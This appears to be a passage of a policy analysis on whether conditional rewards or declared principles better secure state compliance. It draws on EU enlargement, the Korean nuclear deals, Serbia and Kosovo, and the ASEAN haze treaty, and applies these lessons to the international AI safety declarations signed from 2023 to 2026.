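A state can do just enough to earn a reward, for example by passing the law that the giver asked for and never enforcing it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier observed that candidates for EU membership often adopted rules only superficially. According to Baldwin, rewards have one advantage over threats here, because a state that hopes for a reward has a reason to come forward with evidence, whereas a state under threat has no reason to comply if it can avoid detection. But he thought some psychologists went too far in concluding that a giver need not monitor at all, since the target might falsify its evidence or honestly misjudge its own performance. A data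 centre operator that writes its own security reports could likewise falsify them or overestimate its security.

Paying governments to stop harmful behavior can also encourage others to start it. Baldwin argued that if a government is known for buying off its opponents, others have an incentive to oppose it. He mentioned a suggestion, perhaps a joke, that poor countries should keep a small communist threat alive to qualify for American aid. With AI, a government might announce a very large training run mainly so that someone would pay to have it canceled.

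South Korea's case shows how this worry can affect a giver. In 1971 the United States agreed to seek $1.5 billion in military aid for Seoul over five years, partly to calm its fears about the withdrawal of American troops. President Park Chung Hee went ahead with a secret nuclear weapons programme anyway. In December 1975, while the two governments were negotiating over that programme, Seoul asked for $1.5 billion in loans for its conventional forces, and Washington refused. Drezner (1999) argues in *The trouble with carrots* that agreeing would have rewarded Park for starting the programme despite the earlier aid.

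Even a state that complies honestly may stop once it has the reward. A reward already received gives no reason for next year's compliance, so the state goes back to comparing *V* with *C*, plus whatever penalty it still faces. EU membership is hard to take away, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had warned that countries might backslide after joining. Hungary and Poland backslid on democracy, but most new members kept the EU's market rules better than the model predicted. Habit may therefore preserve some of what a reward achieved. To avoid depending on habit, a giver can deliver the reward in instalments, so that the state always has more to gain by complying. Chips suit this fairly well because buyers want newer ones every few years, though nobody can easily take back those already delivered.

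The side offering a reward may also fail to deliver it. Greece blocked the start of Macedonia's membership talks because of a dispute over the country's name, even though the European Commission had repeatedly recommended opening them. Macedonia then slowed its adoption of EU rules. In the inequality, *q* had fallen. Other governments can learn from such a case, so failure to deliver one reward may make several later offers less credible.

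An offer that would otherwise have worked can fail if a rival giver sets easier terms. In the first row of the table, a state that complies expects to receive 8 and spends 4, for an average gain of 4. If it can accept only one offer, another country could win it over with a guaranteed, unconditional gift worth slightly more than 4, which is less than half the original reward. China and Russia had little chance of doing this in the Western Balkans when each accounted for only about 5 percent of the region's trade. A country that could sell good AI chips without asking for inspections would have a better chance.

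Finally, payment may weaken the sense of obligation that would have led a state to act without it. The best-known evidence concerns individuals. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community. About half said they would, but only about a quarter agreed when the researchers asked again with yearly compensation included. Some of these people had apparently seen acceptance as a civic duty and stopped seeing it that way once they were offered money.

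The inequality shows how this could make a reward backfire. A state with *V* = 5 complies at a cost of 4 without being paid. If an unreliable giver offers it a reward of 10 and *V* then falls to 1, the left side drops to 3, below the cost of 4, and the state cheats. It isn't clear how often governments behave this way. Ministers regularly negotiate over aid and trade and may not take offence at being offered a price. Baldwin expected rewards to improve the wider relationship instead, by suggesting sympathy for the target's needs and making it more willing to cooperate later. He called this and his other claims about rewards and threats hypotheses and hadn't tested them.

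### Why rivals find rewards hard to trade

Baldwin pointed out that promises tend to be expensive when they succeed and threats when they fail. If a state does what was asked, whoever promised a reward has to pay it, but whoever threatened a punishment doesn't have to carry it out. Governments enforce most laws with threats for this reason, because punishing the few people who steal is cheaper than rewarding everyone who doesn't. By the same reasoning, paying every country to promise not to train frontier models would mostly send money to countries that were never going to train one.

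It also led Baldwin to expect that rewards would be more useful between states than within them, because threats often fail in international politics. Carrying out a failed threat is costly, while a refused offer costs almost nothing.

Drezner accepts the point about costs but thinks that states rarely offer each other rewards, especially when they are rivals. The book chapter *Identifying Positive Sanctions* (2024) gives some reason for caution, because scholars have studied rewards less than punishments and may have missed some. Still, Drezner gives good reasons why rivals would avoid rewards.

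One problem with conditional rewards is that the giver may be unable to tell whether the other state has kept its commitment. In August 1997 the United States detected unusual seismic activity near Russia's Arctic coast and accused Russia of a secret nuclear test. It kept up the accusation for several months, until outside experts showed that a nuclear explosion couldn't have produced those readings. A giver that misreads the evidence like this might reward a state that cheated or refuse to reward one that complied.

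The two sides of a deal can rarely hand over their goods at the same moment. Whoever receives first can give nothing back, and no court can force it to reciprocate. Drezner thinks international organisations can help by collecting information and by making cheats worry about future deals. They can also turn a vague favour into a visible act. In 1961 the United States agreed to pay for $5 million of airport facilities in Haiti in return for Haiti's vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States, and everyone could see how Haiti voted.

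Governments also worry about what a rival will do with a reward. Before the First World War, France refused to lend to Germany because the money might strengthen Germany. In the late 1980s, American officials withheld large-scale aid from the Soviet Union, partly because they feared that an economic recovery would restart the Cold War. So a government may be most reluctant to offer a reward just when its rival is eager to accept one. Advanced chips are an especially awkward reward for restraint in AI, because a rival could use them to train the models that the giver fears.

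Leaders may also be embarrassed to pay. After North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, in 1968, Baldwin considered it unthinkable that President Johnson would offer to buy it back. Paying did not seem honourable in the way that fighting did.

Drezner tested part of his argument on 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering aid or threatening to cut it. He expected democracies to trade rewards more easily, because a free press makes their conduct easier to see and voters or legislatures can punish leaders who break a promise. The United States offered a reward in 30 of its 51 attempts with democracies (59 percent) and in 38 of its 140 attempts with other governments (27 percent). Of these offers, 26 of the 30 to democracies succeeded, as did 25 of the 38 to other governments.

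Regime type may not be the whole explanation. Many of the democracies were also American allies, and the difference in success rates depends on a small number of failures. The United States presumably made offers where it expected them to work, so the rates don't show what would happen if it offered rewards more widely. Still, two-thirds of the offers to non-democracies succeeded, so a government can sometimes buy a concession even from a country with no free press or competitive elections.

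The Korean cases show how friends and rivals differ. In 1975 the United States could threaten to withdraw support it already gave South Korea, including about $500 million in loans and guarantees for nuclear power, equal to 3.4 percent of South Korea's annual output, and $275 million a year in military aid. South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant it was planning to buy. It depended on the United States for its security and didn't expect repeated threats, so giving in once seemed fairly safe. The earlier help made the threat possible, which is a risk for any state that accepts a reward. A country that builds its economy around another country's AI chips might later face the same kind of pressure.

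North Korea had more reason to fear that one concession would lead to further demands. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later signalled that it would stay in return for new reactors and more trade. The United States first threatened sanctions, although it had no trade or aid to cut off. It offered a reward only after the threats had failed and war looked like the alternative. Under the agreement of October 1994, North Korea would dismantle its existing reactors and admit inspectors. In return, it would receive two reactors less suited to making weapons, fuel oil in the meantime, and lower trade barriers. The estimated cost was $5 billion.

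The exchange was badly timed. North Korea began to receive fuel oil years before it had to allow the inspections that would show whether it had tried to build a weapon. The United States then held back some of the oil and kept its trade barriers, and North Korea threatened to restart its programme. Each side could use the other's failure to justify its own. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The deal did freeze its known plutonium production for most of that time, which the threats of 1993 and 1994 had failed to do.

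### Trade agreements with human rights conditions

Trade agreements allow a more direct comparison of principles and rewards, because some make trade benefits conditional on human rights and others only mention human rights. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton called a human rights standard "hard" if a country's trade benefits depended on meeting it, as in the EU's association agreements with Mediterranean countries, and "soft" if they did not, as in the West African Economic and Monetary Union. She compared both with ordinary human rights treaties, which offer no trade benefits.

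Her argument is close to the external incentives model. Governments often use repression because it keeps them in power or makes their leaders rich, so persuasion has to overcome something they value highly. Even when beliefs change, they change slowly. A trade benefit can work faster because it doesn't require a change of belief. A ruler may still think torture is useful but order less of it to protect the country's exports. Conditions may also help new democratic leaders who want to end abuses but face strong opposition at home.

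Hafner-Burton tested this on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. She found that trade agreements with hard standards often led to less repression, while human rights treaties and trade agreements with soft standards didn't reliably do so. This seems to favour conditional rewards over declared principles. The agreements with soft standards are a useful comparison because their members also benefited from trade. If trade alone reduced repression, these agreements should have reduced it too.

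Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, objected that this research had ignored how countries come to join the agreements. A government that expects to keep abusing its citizens can foresee the penalty and stay out of an agreement with hard standards. Von Stein raised the same screening problem about the IMF's rules. Spilker and Böhmelt compared members with similar countries outside the agreements and found that hard standards were unlikely to improve human rights on their own.

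In individual cases, it is also hard to tell what a reward was for and whether it changed anything. Mauritania set up a government body to deal with slavery and other issues, and in 1999 President Clinton announced that he would grant the country trade benefits. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* treats this as a reward for better human rights, but notes that Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. Soon after the announcement, Mauritania joined a treaty against the worst forms of child labour. The offer may have encouraged that decision, but joining a treaty is also one of the easiest ways to look cooperative.

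The reanalysis weakens Hafner-Burton's estimate of how well conditions worked more than her explanation of how they could work. Spilker and Böhmelt's objection depends on governments taking the conditions seriously, since a government that expected no penalty would have no reason to stay out. But a reward can't restrain a government that turns it down. The most repressive governments have the most to give up, so they need the largest reward, and ordinary trade benefits may be too small. An AI agreement could have the same problem if its reward were enough to persuade countries with no frontier developers but not the few governments that would have to stop a training run.

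## Values and rewards tried on rival neighbours in Europe and Southeast Asia

During the 1990s, European organisations tried both persuasion and rewards on Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania, often over the same law. All four countries wanted to join the European Union. Each had a large minority with ties to a neighbour it distrusted (Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia, ethnic Hungarians in Slovakia and Romania), and many voters opposed giving these minorities more rights. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley, 2004) compared how the four governments responded to persuasion alone with how they responded when membership also depended on the result.

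### Minority laws in four countries

The pressure came from the EU, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The Council of Europe is a human rights body separate from the EU. The OSCE is a security forum whose High Commissioner on National Minorities, Max van der Stoel, visited governments and wrote to them with detailed advice. The OSCE could not offer membership because all four countries already belonged.

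Kelley divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. She tracked legislation from 1991 to 1999, interviewed 76 people, and graded each outcome as compatible, partly compatible or incompatible with international standards. She counted a case as pressure by norms alone if the organisations used visits, letters, reports or public criticism without attaching concrete incentives. She counted it as membership conditionality only if an organisation explicitly tied its recommendation to admission. If the tie was only implied, she counted the case as norms alone, which if anything makes norms look more effective than they were.

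| Pressure on the government | Cases | Compatible | Partly compatible | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Norms alone | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Norms plus a membership condition | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

When an organisation made membership conditional on the change, governments made at least part of it in 16 of 19 cases (84 percent). When organisations relied on norms alone, governments did so in 7 of 25 cases (28 percent), not much more often than when no organisation got involved (4 of 20, or 20 percent). Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who listened politely to van der Stoel and mocked his suggestions once he had left.

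Domestic opposition explains much of the difference. It was strong in 33 cases. Norms alone were tried in 15 of these and produced no fully compatible laws and three partly compatible ones. Adding a membership condition produced a fully compatible law in 7 of 12 attempts. In Kelley's statistical model, the chance of full success against strong opposition is 3 percent with norms alone and 57 percent with a condition. Against weak opposition, the chances are 74 and 99 percent, though the 74 percent figure rests on five or fewer cases. Persuasion helped improve Romania's education law and Latvia's labour law, so it can work where few politicians have much to lose.

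The organisations chose where to attach conditions, and they might have reserved them for cases where they expected to succeed. Kelley's figures show little sign of this. Opposition was strong in 63 percent of the cases with a condition and in 60 percent of those with norms alone. But the organisations may have chosen on other grounds, such as how close a country was to joining, and the 64 cases are not fully independent.

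No organisation used a condition without also trying to persuade, so the numbers can't show what a condition would achieve by itself. Kelley tried to separate the two effects by looking at when governments acted and how politicians explained their decisions. The politicians seldom claimed that the new laws were right. Guntars Krasts, Latvia's prime minister in 1998, said of one concession that there was "no other way to get a positive progress report from the EU".

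Conditions failed most often in Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar. His government refused to restore bilingual school certificates and insisted on changing the election rules, even with EU membership at stake. Slovakia would have gained from joining, but Mečiar benefited personally from some of the policies the EU wanted him to give up.

### Six years of advice and eighteen months of pressure

Estonia's law on stateless children shows the two methods used one after the other. When Estonia became independent in 1991, up to 400,000 of its 1.4 million people were stateless, and most of them spoke no Estonian. Their children were often born stateless too. Starting in 1992, the OSCE urged the government to let these children become citizens, without success.

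Van der Stoel repeated the advice in April 1997. Prime Minister Mart Siimann, who led a weak minority government, said that it would not change the principles of the citizenship law. Mart Nutt, a member of parliament who had helped write that law, called the recommendation potentially dangerous to Estonian independence. In a poll that year, 44 percent of ethnic Estonians agreed that only families who had been citizens before 1940 had a right to citizenship.

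In July 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its assessment of the countries that wanted to join. It told Estonia to consider ways to make it easier for stateless children to naturalise. On 9 December, a few days before EU leaders met to decide which countries to invite to membership talks, the Estonian government took up an amendment for children born in the country after 26 February 1992.

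The amendment failed twice in early 1998. The government tried again as membership talks were about to open, and the amendment passed the first of three readings but then stalled. In its next report, in November, the Commission called the delay regrettable. A European commissioner met the Estonian president the following day, and OSCE staff flew to Tallinn to lobby undecided members of parliament. Parliament passed the amendment in December.

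The OSCE came up with the idea for the law and probably won it some of the last votes. But Estonia's reason to act came from the EU, since it acted each time a decision or report on its membership was near. Members of parliament also told Kelley that the EU was the reason. She thinks the law would probably have passed eventually without the OSCE's lobbying, which is plausible but hard to test.

The Council of Europe's dealings with Latvia and Romania suggest that the timing of a reward also matters. In 1994 Latvia's parliament passed a citizenship law that would have naturalised about 2,000 people a year. At that rate, naturalising the country's 700,000 non-citizens would have taken 350 years. The Council refused to admit Latvia with the quota in place, and parliament removed it within weeks. By contrast, the Council invited Romania to join in 1993 while asking it to pass a law on minorities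 as soon as possible. Romania made little progress after joining, and its government went on to form a coalition with three nationalist parties. The law never passed. Romania's nationalists might have blocked it anyway, but the Council had already given up its best means of pressing them when it admitted the country.

### What happened after the reward was paid

Kelley found that none of the laws she studied were reversed, but she did not take this as proof that governments had come to believe in them, because for most of the period they still had EU membership to win. *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* (Schimmelfennig, 2005) treats socialisation as reinforcement, in which the benefits of compliance must keep outweighing the costs for years. Schimmelfennig argues that the conditions for joining the EU and NATO were necessary for lasting compliance among the Central and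 East European countries that had been violating liberal norms.

Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia joined the EU in 2004 and Romania in 2007, so the EU could no longer offer them membership as a reward. Estonia later went further than the EU had asked. Since 2016 it has given citizenship automatically at birth to children of stateless parents, unless the parents refuse, and Latvia adopted a similar rule in 2020. By then the issue mattered less and the concession was a small one, because stateless people had fallen from about a third of Estonia's population in 1992 to about 6 percent.

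Language laws, by contrast, became more restrictive. In 2009 Slovakia introduced fines of up to €5,000 for breaches of its state language law. The fines alarmed its Hungarian minority, though a later government reduced them. Latvia passed laws in 2018 and 2022 that phased out teaching in Russian. By then Russia's conduct in Ukraine had changed the politics of language, so the missing EU reward is at most part of the explanation. Still, these examples fit a pattern in which governments kept the concessions that had become politically easy to maintain and reopened the ones that voters still cared about.

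Backsliding on the independence of courts and the press was more serious, especially in Hungary. The EU could no longer withhold membership, so in December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion in regional funds for Hungary.

### Serbia and Kosovo

Serbia and Kosovo have to make concessions to each other, whereas the governments in Kelley's study mostly had to make them to their own residents. They fought a war in 1998 and 1999, Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and Serbia still claims the territory. No regional court can settle their disputes, but the EU has mediated between them since 2011 and has offered each of them progress towards membership. They have reached two main agreements.

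| | Brussels Agreement, 2013 | Ohrid arrangements, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kosovo's main promise** | Set up an association of ten Serb-majority municipalities | Give its Serb community a level of self-management |
| **Serbia's main promise** | Wind down its own institutions in northern Kosovo | Accept Kosovo's documents and stop opposing its entry into international organisations |
| **Reward** | Membership talks for Serbia and a trade and cooperation agreement for Kosovo | Progress towards membership, plus aid once everything is in place |
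| **Credibility** | High for these early steps, low for membership itself | Low for both countries |
| **Implemented** | Local elections, and Serb police and judges in Kosovo's system until they resigned in 2022 | Some practical steps, such as Serbia's acceptance of Kosovo licence plates |
| **Not implemented** | The association | The association, and Serbia's promise on international organisations |

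#### The Brussels Agreement

The association was central to the 2013 deal and is the subject of six of its fifteen points (Group for Legal and Political Studies, *ASSOCIATION OF SERB MAJORITY MUNICIPALITIES IN KOSOVO*, 2017). Serbs wanted it to protect their collective rights, while many Kosovo Albanians feared that Belgrade would use it to run part of their country.

The first rewards came quickly. EU leaders agreed in June 2013 to open membership talks with Serbia, and the talks began the following January. Kosovo signed its agreement with the EU in October 2015. The early promises were also kept fairly well. In November 2013 the four northern municipalities held their first local elections under Kosovo law, according to Dialogue Info's *Local Elections/Establishment of Serb-majority Municipalities*. Serb police officers, and later judges, joined Kosovo's institutions.

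The association was not established, although the two sides agreed on its general outline in August 2015. That December, Kosovo's Constitutional Court ruled that parts of the text did not meet constitutional standards. By then both governments had received the most immediate rewards, and Kosovo's leaders would have had to sacrifice a great deal of political support to revive the plan.

Neither Kosovo nor Serbia could count on the next rewards. Five EU members don't recognise Kosovo, and any of them can block its application. Kosovo also had reason to doubt smaller promises. The Commission said in 2018 that Kosovo had met all the conditions for visa-free travel, but EU governments did not allow it until January 2024. Serbia's membership talks moved slowly, and its government could expect to wait many years to join but to lose votes at the next election for any concession over Kosovo. In the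 previous section's inequality, *q* was low and *C* was high for both governments.

The two sides then lost some of what they had achieved. In November 2022, Serb mayors, judges and police in the north resigned together after Kosovo ordered drivers to replace licence plates issued by Serbia. Serbs boycotted the elections to replace the mayors, so ethnic Albanians won them with a turnout below 4 percent. When the new mayors took office in May 2023, clashes injured dozens of NATO peacekeepers. By April 2026 the association still did not exist, and *The Brussels Agreement 13 years on* (Saicic, 2026) described the EU as unable or unwilling to compel its creation.

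#### The Ohrid arrangements

The EU brokered the new deal after those resignations and before the clashes. The leaders accepted the main text on 27 February 2023. On 18 March they accepted an annex, negotiated at Ohrid in North Macedonia, on how to carry it out. Neither leader signed. According to Kosmo's *Kosovo-Serbien-Dialog* (2026), Serbia argues that signing would amount to recognising Kosovo, while Kosovo argues that Serbia isn't firmly bound without a signature. The EU says the deal is legally binding on both.

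The annex made the promises part of each country's path to membership. It also promised a package of aid, but no money would be paid until the EU found that both sides had carried out every provision. This protected the EU from paying for half a deal. However, a government that took one difficult step would receive nothing from the package for it, and could lose the whole reward if the other government refused to carry out its part.

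In September 2023, armed Kosovo Serbs attacked Kosovo police at the village of Banjska. Milan Radoičić, a Kosovo Serb politician, took responsibility and remained free in Serbia. Prime Minister Albin Kurti of Kosovo has since made Radoičić's surrender a condition for returning to high-level talks. European Western Balkans' *Sørensen* (2026) reports that Kurti also demands that both sides sign the agreement and that Serbia withdraw a letter limiting what it would accept. Serbia insists on the association. Each government wants the other to act first, and neither expects to be rewarded for acting alone.

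The leaders of Kosovo and Serbia last met together with EU mediators in September 2023. Both came to Brussels in June 2024 but did not meet jointly. Their chief negotiators last met jointly on 11 September 2025, according to Albeu's *Kosovo-Serbia negotiations remain deadlocked, with no clear path forward*. In May 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that both leaders had agreed to meet, but that another election in Kosovo had delayed the meeting.

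In its November 2026 report, quoted in Klan Kosova's *BE*, the Commission found both sides at fault. It said Kosovo kept acting against its obligations through police and administrative action against Serbian-supported services. Serbia kept lobbying against Kosovo's membership of the Council of Europe and Interpol, and had taken no meaningful step to hold anyone accountable for the Banjska attack. The Commission described northern Kosovo as calm but fragile.

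The EU has used money to enforce one demand, that Kosovo's government ease tensions in the north. After the violence of May 2023, it suspended financial support and high-level contacts for Kosovo. It lifted these measures around the end of 2025, after Serbs had voted in local elections again and taken back the northern town halls. Kosovo complained throughout that the EU had punished only one side. The pressure may have contributed to the calmer handover, but Serb parties also had to end their boycott. Kosovo still hasn't created the association.

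### A price list for reform

The EU's Growth Plan seems to fix several of these faults. It offers the six Western Balkan countries €6 billion between 2024 and 2027, a third in grants and the rest in cheap loans. Each government agreed a list of reforms with the Commission, with a set payment for each one. The Commission checks progress twice a year and pays for the reforms it finds complete. A government that misses a deadline gets extra time, but if it still doesn't finish the reform, it loses the money permanently. Governments can therefore earn money from reform without waiting decades for membership, and they can calculate how much a delay would cost them.

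Albania had received €398.5 million by December 2026, North Macedonia €212.8 million and Montenegro €170.1 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia with €338m for reforms*. Most of the reforms that earned payment were in areas such as food safety, digital skills in schools and the management of state companies. The Commission also plans to give these three countries some of the money that slower neighbours forfeited. This makes its threat to withhold payment more believable, because other governments now want the money.

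Serbia and Kosovo must also engage constructively in the talks on normalising their relations before they can receive anything, as Albeu's *Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia benefit from the Growth Plan* explains. This should be the clearest case of a reward for regional cooperation, but the payments have mostly depended on other things.

Serbia received €56.5 million of its €1.58 billion allocation in January 2026, according to Kapic (2026), in *Kos*. Its talks with Kosovo had been stuck for more than two years. The same month, Serbia's ruling coalition changed the laws on judges and prosecutors in ways that critics said limited their independence. The EU stopped all Growth Plan payments to Serbia because of these changes rather than the stalled talks, and Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, announced at the end of April that payments would not resume until Serbia repaired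 the damage.

This demand was specific, because the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, had listed the changes it wanted. Serbia's minister for European integration said the government accepted them, and officials expected new laws by the end of May, according to European Western Balkans' *Commission to withold Growth Plan funding for Serbia* (2026). But the funding did not resume that year. In November, RTS's *ЕУ* reported that an election victory by the Student List could help unblock part of it. The list came out of the protest movement against the old government, so voters had many reasons to support it besides EU money. Serbia could still lose about €265 million permanently by the end of 2026, according to RTS's *План раста ЕУ*.

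Kosovo's trouble was mostly political deadlock at home. Its parliament did not ratify the funding agreements until February 2026, and the Commission advanced Kosovo €61.8 million in April. Kosovo completed seven of the 13 reforms due by the end of June, so it will lose the money for the other six. In July it asked for a first regular payment of up to €153.4 million. The Commission was still assessing that request in December, including whether Kosovo met the preconditions, according to Albeu's *Payments from the Growth Plan for Kosovo could begin in January*. The Commission might still refuse on the ground that Kosovo has not engaged constructively with Serbia, but so far its public explanations for the missing payments have concerned judges and unfinished reforms.

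The plan sets a payment for teaching digital skills but none for creating the association or for ending a campaign against Kosovo's entry to Interpol. According to the external incentives model, a vague demand such as "constructive engagement" lets a government delay. Each side can say it is ready to talk once the other does its part.

A clearer reward might not be enough. Serbia's whole allocation is about €400 million a year, less than half a percent of its economic output, and most of it is loans. Kosovo's is about 2 percent of its output, which is more tempting. Donika Emini, an analyst quoted in Klan Kosova's *Dialogu në ngërç*, thinks that money alone won't persuade either side, and that the political rewards of 2013 worked better. The record supports her on the early steps, since those rewards led to elections and new uniforms for police officers, but they never led to the association.

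### The haze over Southeast Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has tried to curb smoke from fires in Indonesia almost entirely through shared commitments. Farmers and plantation companies there clear land with fire, and drained peat can burn underground for weeks. In dry years the smoke closes schools and airports in Singapore and Malaysia. After severe fires in 1997 and 1998, all ten ASEAN members signed the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in June 2002.

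The agreement is a binding treaty that requires members to prevent and monitor fires, pass the necessary laws, and respond when neighbours ask for information. But it offers no reward for complying and no penalty for failing to. Members settle disputes by consultation and negotiation, and foreign firefighters can enter only with the consent of the country where the fires are. ASEAN later took a similarly voluntary approach in its guide to AI.

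The ASEAN haze treaty came into force in November 2003 without Indonesia, the country whose participation mattered most. Indonesia's parliament declined to ratify it in 2008. Some legislators worried about sovereignty, and some wanted neighbours to do more in return about illegally logged Indonesian timber. Peer pressure had little effect for a decade. Then in June 2013 smoke pushed Singapore's air pollution index to a record 401, where anything above 300 is hazardous. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono apologised to Singapore and Malaysia. Parliament approved the treaty in September 2014, and Indonesia completed ratification in January 2015, the last of the ten ASEAN members to do so.

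Later in 2015, Indonesia had its worst fires since the 1990s. They burned about 2.6 million hectares, and the World Bank estimated the damage to Indonesia at about $16 billion. The fires aren't a fair test of the treaty, because that year had a strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that dries out much of Indonesia. The government also deserves little credit for the smaller fires from 2020 to 2022, which burned between 0.2 and 0.4 million hectares a year, because those years were wet.

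Comparing dry years with one another is fairer. Indonesia's forestry ministry counted about 1.6 million burned hectares in 2019 and 1.2 million in the El Niño year of 2023, down from 2.6 million in 2015. This suggests some real improvement, although droughts differ and the one in 2015 was especially severe.

The treaty is probably not the main cause. After 2015 Indonesia set up an agency to restore peatland and stopped new clearing of peat. Its own people had breathed the worst of the smoke and its economy had borne most of the damage, so it had good reason to act without any promise to Singapore. The treaty also did not settle arguments between its members. Indonesia and Malaysia did not share maps of who held which plantation, citing their own laws. In 2019 and 2023, Indonesia's environment minister disputed that her country's fires were to blame for her neighbours' haze.

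Singapore lost patience with voluntary cooperation and in 2014 passed a law that lets it fine companies up to S$2 million for causing haze, wherever they start the fire. In 2010 Norway tried rewards, offering Indonesia up to $1 billion for cutting emissions from deforestation. A year later Indonesia suspended new permits to clear primary forest and peat, but existing permits stayed valid, which limited the suspension's effect. Indonesia ended the arrangement in 2021, complaining that Norway hadn't paid for reductions already made. After the two governments reached a new agreement in 2022, Norway paid $56 million. The offer seems to have produced a policy faster than the haze treaty did, but Norway weakened it by paying late.

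### Limits of the comparison

European governments could offer EU membership, an unusually large reward. It brings access to a vast market, regional funds, the right to work in other member states and a vote on EU rules, and it also gave the Baltic states more security against Russia. A country that joins an AI agreement in return for chips or money would get much less. The results for Serbia and Kosovo are a better guide to what a smaller or less certain reward can achieve when the demand affects something a government considers vital.

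The EU was also far stronger than the countries it was trying to influence. Estonia had 1.4 million people and little that the EU needed. Its foreign minister, Toomas Ilves, remarked at the time that Estonia could accept the EU's terms or stay out. Neither the United States nor China has that kind of advantage over the other.

None of these states had to give up a strategic technology. Estonia could have repealed its citizenship law a year later and been roughly where it started. But a government that halts a training run may lose a lead it can't win back, so it would want a reward large enough to cover that risk. The closest thing to a strategic sacrifice here would be Serbia abandoning its claim to Kosovo, which no reward has persuaded it to do.

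Compliance was also much easier to check than it would be for AI. Anyone could read Latvia's citizenship law or see that Kosovo had no association of Serb municipalities, and satellites can spot a burning plantation. An inspector looking for a forbidden AI training run would have to get inside the data centre and understand what the machines were doing.

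## What became of the AI safety declarations states have signed

Governments have so far dealt with each other on AI safety almost entirely through declared principles. They issued six main texts between November 2023 and November 2026.

| Text | Date | Signatories | US and China | What states promised | Monitoring | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | To cooperate on research into frontier AI risks and meet again | None | None |
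| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US only | To support safety institutes and links between them | None | None |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60, including the EU | China only | Almost nothing on safety | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Both | Nothing specific | None | None, though it welcomes voluntary sharing of AI resources |
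| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Neither | Little themselves, but they ask companies to test models | Proposed, but not created | None |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Six or nine countries, plus companies | Neither | To publish test results and protect whistleblowers | None | None |

Some declarations gained signatories after their launch. The Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy of *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) names 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Twenty countries and the European Commission launched the Call for Control on 21 September, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes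 frontier AI control call*.

The number of countries that signed the Paris Call is less clear. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. But according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting. The Dutch list may therefore include governments that attended without signing, or that signed slightly later.

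### Did wide support require vague wording?

The New Delhi Declaration has about ten times as many signatory countries as the Paris Call, even by the Dutch count, but it commits them to much less. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI and "recognize" a shared collection of testing tools, neither of which commits them to any action. According to The Brussels Times, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that Washington rejected any global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which was consistent with that position because the text doesn't impose any governance.

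The Paris Call is more specific. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model tests in a standard format and to gather them in a public collection. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to design their models so that they can be shut down, including during training.

However, many of these promises have exceptions. Developers will support outside testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could carry on as before. Governments agree to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states might supervise models in different ways.

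These two texts are only weak evidence that governments get wide support by keeping the wording vague. India wanted a summit about spreading the benefits of AI, so its declaration might have ignored risk even with only ten signatories. The Paris list looks short partly because the meeting was small. Only nine national leaders took part, including President Macron of France, so between two-thirds and all of them signed.

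The Paris statement of February 2025 shows that vague wording doesn't guarantee support. About 60 signatories endorsed its general principles on open, ethical and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that restricting AI would paralyse a promising technology. A stricter text might have won British support, but it would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

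Whether the United States and China both signed a declaration is more informative than the total number of signatories. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only declarations that both countries endorsed. At Bletchley, the two rivals agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the declaration did not require any government to test a model or report an incident. Whenever a text went further, at least one of the two did not endorse it.

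*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, contains the most demanding language, but most of its demands apply to parties other than the signatories. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, which did not sign.

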